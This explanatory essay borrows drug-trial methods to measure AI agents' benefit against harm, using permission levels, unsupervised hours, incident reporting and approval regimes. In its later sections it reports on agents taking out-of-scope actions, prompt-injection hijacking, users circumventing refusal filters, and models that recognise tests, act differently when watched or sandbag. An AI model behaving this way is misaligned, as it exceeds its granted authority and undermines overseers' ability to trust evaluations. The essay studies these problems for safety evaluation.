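Xu found no single smallest set of permissions that would suffice for about 30% to 33% of tasks in Microsoft's table and 3.2% in Google's. Xu generated the tasks from the tables, so these percentages don't show how often working agents encounter this problem. Microsoft rates most of its permissions from 1 to 4. Two permissions that would each suffice for the same task are both rated 4, although one covers 355 operations and the other covers 11.

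*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) therefore scores an agent's authority on six scales, which include changing data, reaching outside systems and seeing secrets. It penalizes only authority beyond what the task requires. A developer who wants a single dose scale can instead define a series of authority levels, each including everything in the level below, much as a drug company sells a combination pill in several strengths. The resulting dose-response curve would apply only to that series.

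### Hours without supervision

Time can serve as the dose because it is a proper numerical scale, but more time also means more opportunity for harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 0.5% chance of going outside its task in each hour. The chance of at least one such action is 3.9% in eight hours and 18% in forty, even though the hourly risk stays the same. Evaluators should therefore also report harm per hour, as drug investigators report events per patient-year. Longer runs usually involve harder tasks, so evaluators should keep the tasks the same and vary only how often a person checks the work.

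Exposure can also last longer than the task. *CreepScope* (2026) tests whether an agent could still use a permission after the legitimate need for it has ended, which resembles measuring how long a drug stays in the blood.

### An invented example with four permission levels

A hypothetical company tests an office agent in 1,000 runs at each of four permission levels. At level 1 the agent can read the files for its task. At level 2 it can also edit them, at level 3 it can edit every file in the department and send email, and at level 4 it has administrator rights. An out-of-scope action is anything the task didn't call for, such as opening personnel records.

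| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | 20% | 60% | 80% | 84% |
| Runs with an out-of-scope action | 1% | 2% | 6% | 20% |
| Success, all in scope | 20% | 59% | 75% | 66% |
| Failure, all in scope | 79% | 39% | 19% | 14% |
| Success, with an out-of-scope action | 0% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| Failure, with an out-of-scope action | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |

Success passes 50% at level 2, but out-of-scope runs never reach 50%, so there is no TD50. The company could set a lower threshold for harm, such as 5%, which the agent passes at level 3. Dividing 3 by 2 gives an index of 1.5. But if the company had labelled the levels by the number of systems the agent can reach, say 1, 5, 50 and 500, the same results would give an index of 10. The index changes because the level numbers only rank the levels, unlike doses in milligrams, where 20 mg is twice 10 mg. The company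 can still find a window without a ratio, since level 2 is the only level with success above 50% and out-of-scope runs below 5%.

The NNT and NNH don't depend on the labels. Moving from level 2 to level 3 has an NNT of 5 and an NNH of 25, so the company gets five more completed tasks for each extra out-of-scope run. Moving from level 3 to level 4 has an NNT of 25 and an NNH of about 7, so the company gets more than three extra out-of-scope runs for each extra completed task.

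In a joint ranking like DOOR, the company could put in-scope success first, then in-scope failure, then the two out-of-scope results. A run at level 3 then has a 57% probability of a better result than a run at level 2, counting ties as half. On the same measure, a run at level 4 has a 44% probability against level 3 and 50% against level 2. Level 4 matches level 2, although ten times as many of its runs go out of scope, because the extra successes offset the extra harm. In the individual results, 18 of every 84 successes at level 4 involved an out-of-scope action, which a score for task success alone would not show.

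None of these methods distinguishes an agent that opened a personnel file from one that deleted it. To choose between levels 2 and 3, the company would need a severity scale for out-of-scope actions, like the one cancer trials use for adverse events.

### Methods that carry over from drug trials

AI evaluators can use much of the method of drug trials without a therapeutic index, including naming the harms in advance. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that researchers have no agreed criteria for judging limits on an agent's permissions. It recommends measuring wrongly denied actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

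Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes register uplift studies in advance and restrict access to the plans, which could help attackers. They also want researchers to claim safety only if an effect's whole plausible range falls within preset limits, a requirement similar to FDA's 2008 rule for diabetes drugs. But they advise against strict corrections for multiple comparisons because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm.

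A search for unexpected harms is just as useful. In a trauma treatment called imaginal exposure, patients deliberately relive a memory. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) found that models responded to remembered assaults and accidents as if the events were happening now, and interrupted the therapy with reassurance and emergency instructions. The replies would have scored well on standard safety benchmarks, which test for toxic language and refusals.

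Steering studies can miss side effects in a similar way, because researchers usually check only a few that they picked themselves. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) instead measured how steering one behaviour affected others, across 67 behaviours in three models. Steering each behaviour and measuring the other 66 would give 4,422 possible side effects per model. If steering had no side effects, about 221 of these would still be statistically significant by chance at the 5% level. As with a long table of adverse events, a second test would have to confirm any significant results.

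Some researchers already report benefit and harm together. The AgentDojo benchmark measures both how well agents do harmless tasks and how often hidden instructions hijack them. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines helpfulness and harmlessness as two conditions and counts a result as a failure if it violates either. Under this rule, usefulness cannot make up for harm, but a mildly unhelpful answer and a dangerous one count as equal failures.

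### Incident reports

Developers could also copy drug regulation's monitoring of products after release. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, relies largely on news stories. Like a regulator's file of suspected drug reactions, it has no count of how many people used each product, and publicity affects which incidents are included.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The deadlines resemble those for drug companies, but a critical safety incident is defined much more narrowly than an adverse event. The definition includes, for example, loss of control of a model if it causes death or injury, but would normally exclude an agent deleting a customer's files. Drug investigators record minor and doubtful events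 too, because a pattern among them may be the first sign of something worse.

An AI company that runs its model on its own computers has an advantage over drug regulators, because it can count every conversation. It could therefore calculate how often a problem occurs instead of only collecting reports. But the logs don't show what users did with the answers, and developers have no logs when people download a model and run it themselves.

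### Misuse, third parties and adapting users

A model that can find a software flaw for the owner to repair can also find one for an attacker to exploit. Benefit and harm come from the same capability, so making the model less capable would reduce both, and the user's purpose matters more than any dose. Drug regulators separate such effects by controlling who gets a drug. A developer can similarly restrict dangerous capabilities to vetted users and measure benefit and harm separately in each group. This works only as long as other people can't steal vetted users' accounts or the model.

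As with opioids, an AI system may harm someone other than its user. The comparison with drugs works fairly well here, since FDA also considers the risk of spreading disease when it reviews medicines for infections. AI testers can measure third-party harm better than drug investigators can, because in a simulated network they can record what an agent does to everyone's systems. But the owner of a damaged system never agreed to the risk, which is a reason to set a separate limit on third-party harm instead of offsetting it against the user's benefit.

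Users also look for ways around a safeguard and share them, so a refusal filter can become less effective without any change to the filter. Antibiotics similarly become less effective as bacteria develop resistance, so doctors test for resistance and change treatment. To make similar tests of AI systems precise, Villa and colleagues specify what an attacker can do, such as see the inside of the model, alter its prompts or tamper with its training data, and ask whether the system stays safe against that attacker. A claim of safety then applies only to attackers with those powers.

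### Models that recognise tests

A drug molecule acts the same way in a trial as it does after approval, but a language model may not, because the wording of a test can affect its behaviour. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models at the time, would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real-use one 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

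A model's recognition that it is being tested matters if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that OpenAI models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned that they were being tested, and more when the researchers suppressed that awareness. Vaccaro and colleagues mention that a model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which is called sandbagging. A long series of test runs without a harmful action therefore limits the plausible rate of harm only for runs in which the model behaves as it did in the test.

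Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real conversations, and they can compare the results with what happens after release. A safeguard is stronger if it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however sophisticated its reasoning. Withholding credentials helps with agents that need them to act, but it doesn't stop a model from giving a dangerous answer in plain text.

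### Catastrophic harms

Rates are a poor guide when a single event could outweigh all the benefits. Suppose an agent would shut down a hospital network in one run in 10 million. By the rule of three, testers would need about 30 million realistic runs without a shutdown to rule out a higher rate. The calculation also assumes that runs fail independently, but every copy of a model has the same flaws. One unusual input could make thousands of copies fail on the same day, much as one contaminated batch of a drug can harm many patients.

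Such harms therefore don't belong in an index or a joint ranking, where enough small benefits could cancel them out. A developer can instead limit the worst possible outcome, for example by keeping the agent off hospital networks, and weigh benefit against ordinary harm within that limit. Dose-finding trials follow a similar order when they exclude overly toxic doses before comparing the rest.

### Proposals for drug-style approval

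In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt proposed a federal agency that could keep some algorithms off the market until it had evidence that they were safe and effective. In *Safe before sale* (2023), a report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop recommended that the most capable general-purpose models should need regulators' approval before release, with the burden of proof on the developer.

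In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell found several weak points in the idea of FDA-style approval for AI. The product is hard to define, since one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third build it into a service. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some of the harms, and some could spread. Carpenter and Ezell thought better tests and experience with other AI rules might overcome part of the difficulty.

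Drug law suggests a partial answer to the problem of defining the product. The FDA approves a drug only for stated uses, and under its guidance the case for a drug is stronger if a lower dose keeps a meaningful benefit with more acceptable risks. A regulator could likewise approve a model for a stated use, with stated permissions and safeguards. The hypothetical office agent might get approval at level 2 but not at level 4.

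The label would need to be detailed, because the damage a method causes can depend on the language. When Yang and colleagues tested steering in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish instead of English, most methods kept their intended effect but caused more damage. With one method, the average loss in the relevance of answers to the question rose from 0.34 to 0.72 on a two-point scale.

Frequent updates are a harder problem, because a large human trial can take months and a model may change within weeks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest forecasting a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores:

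U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Here each B is a benchmark score and each β is a weight estimated from trials of earlier models. Developers would run new human trials as occasional checks and whenever the forecast passed a set limit. A generic drug's maker also avoids repeating the original trials, but it has to show bioequivalence, and a benchmark score doesn't show that a new model is equivalent to earlier ones. With ten past trials and ten benchmarks, the formula could fit every earlier result exactly and still predict the next model's results poorly, especially if that model had an ability that earlier ones lacked.
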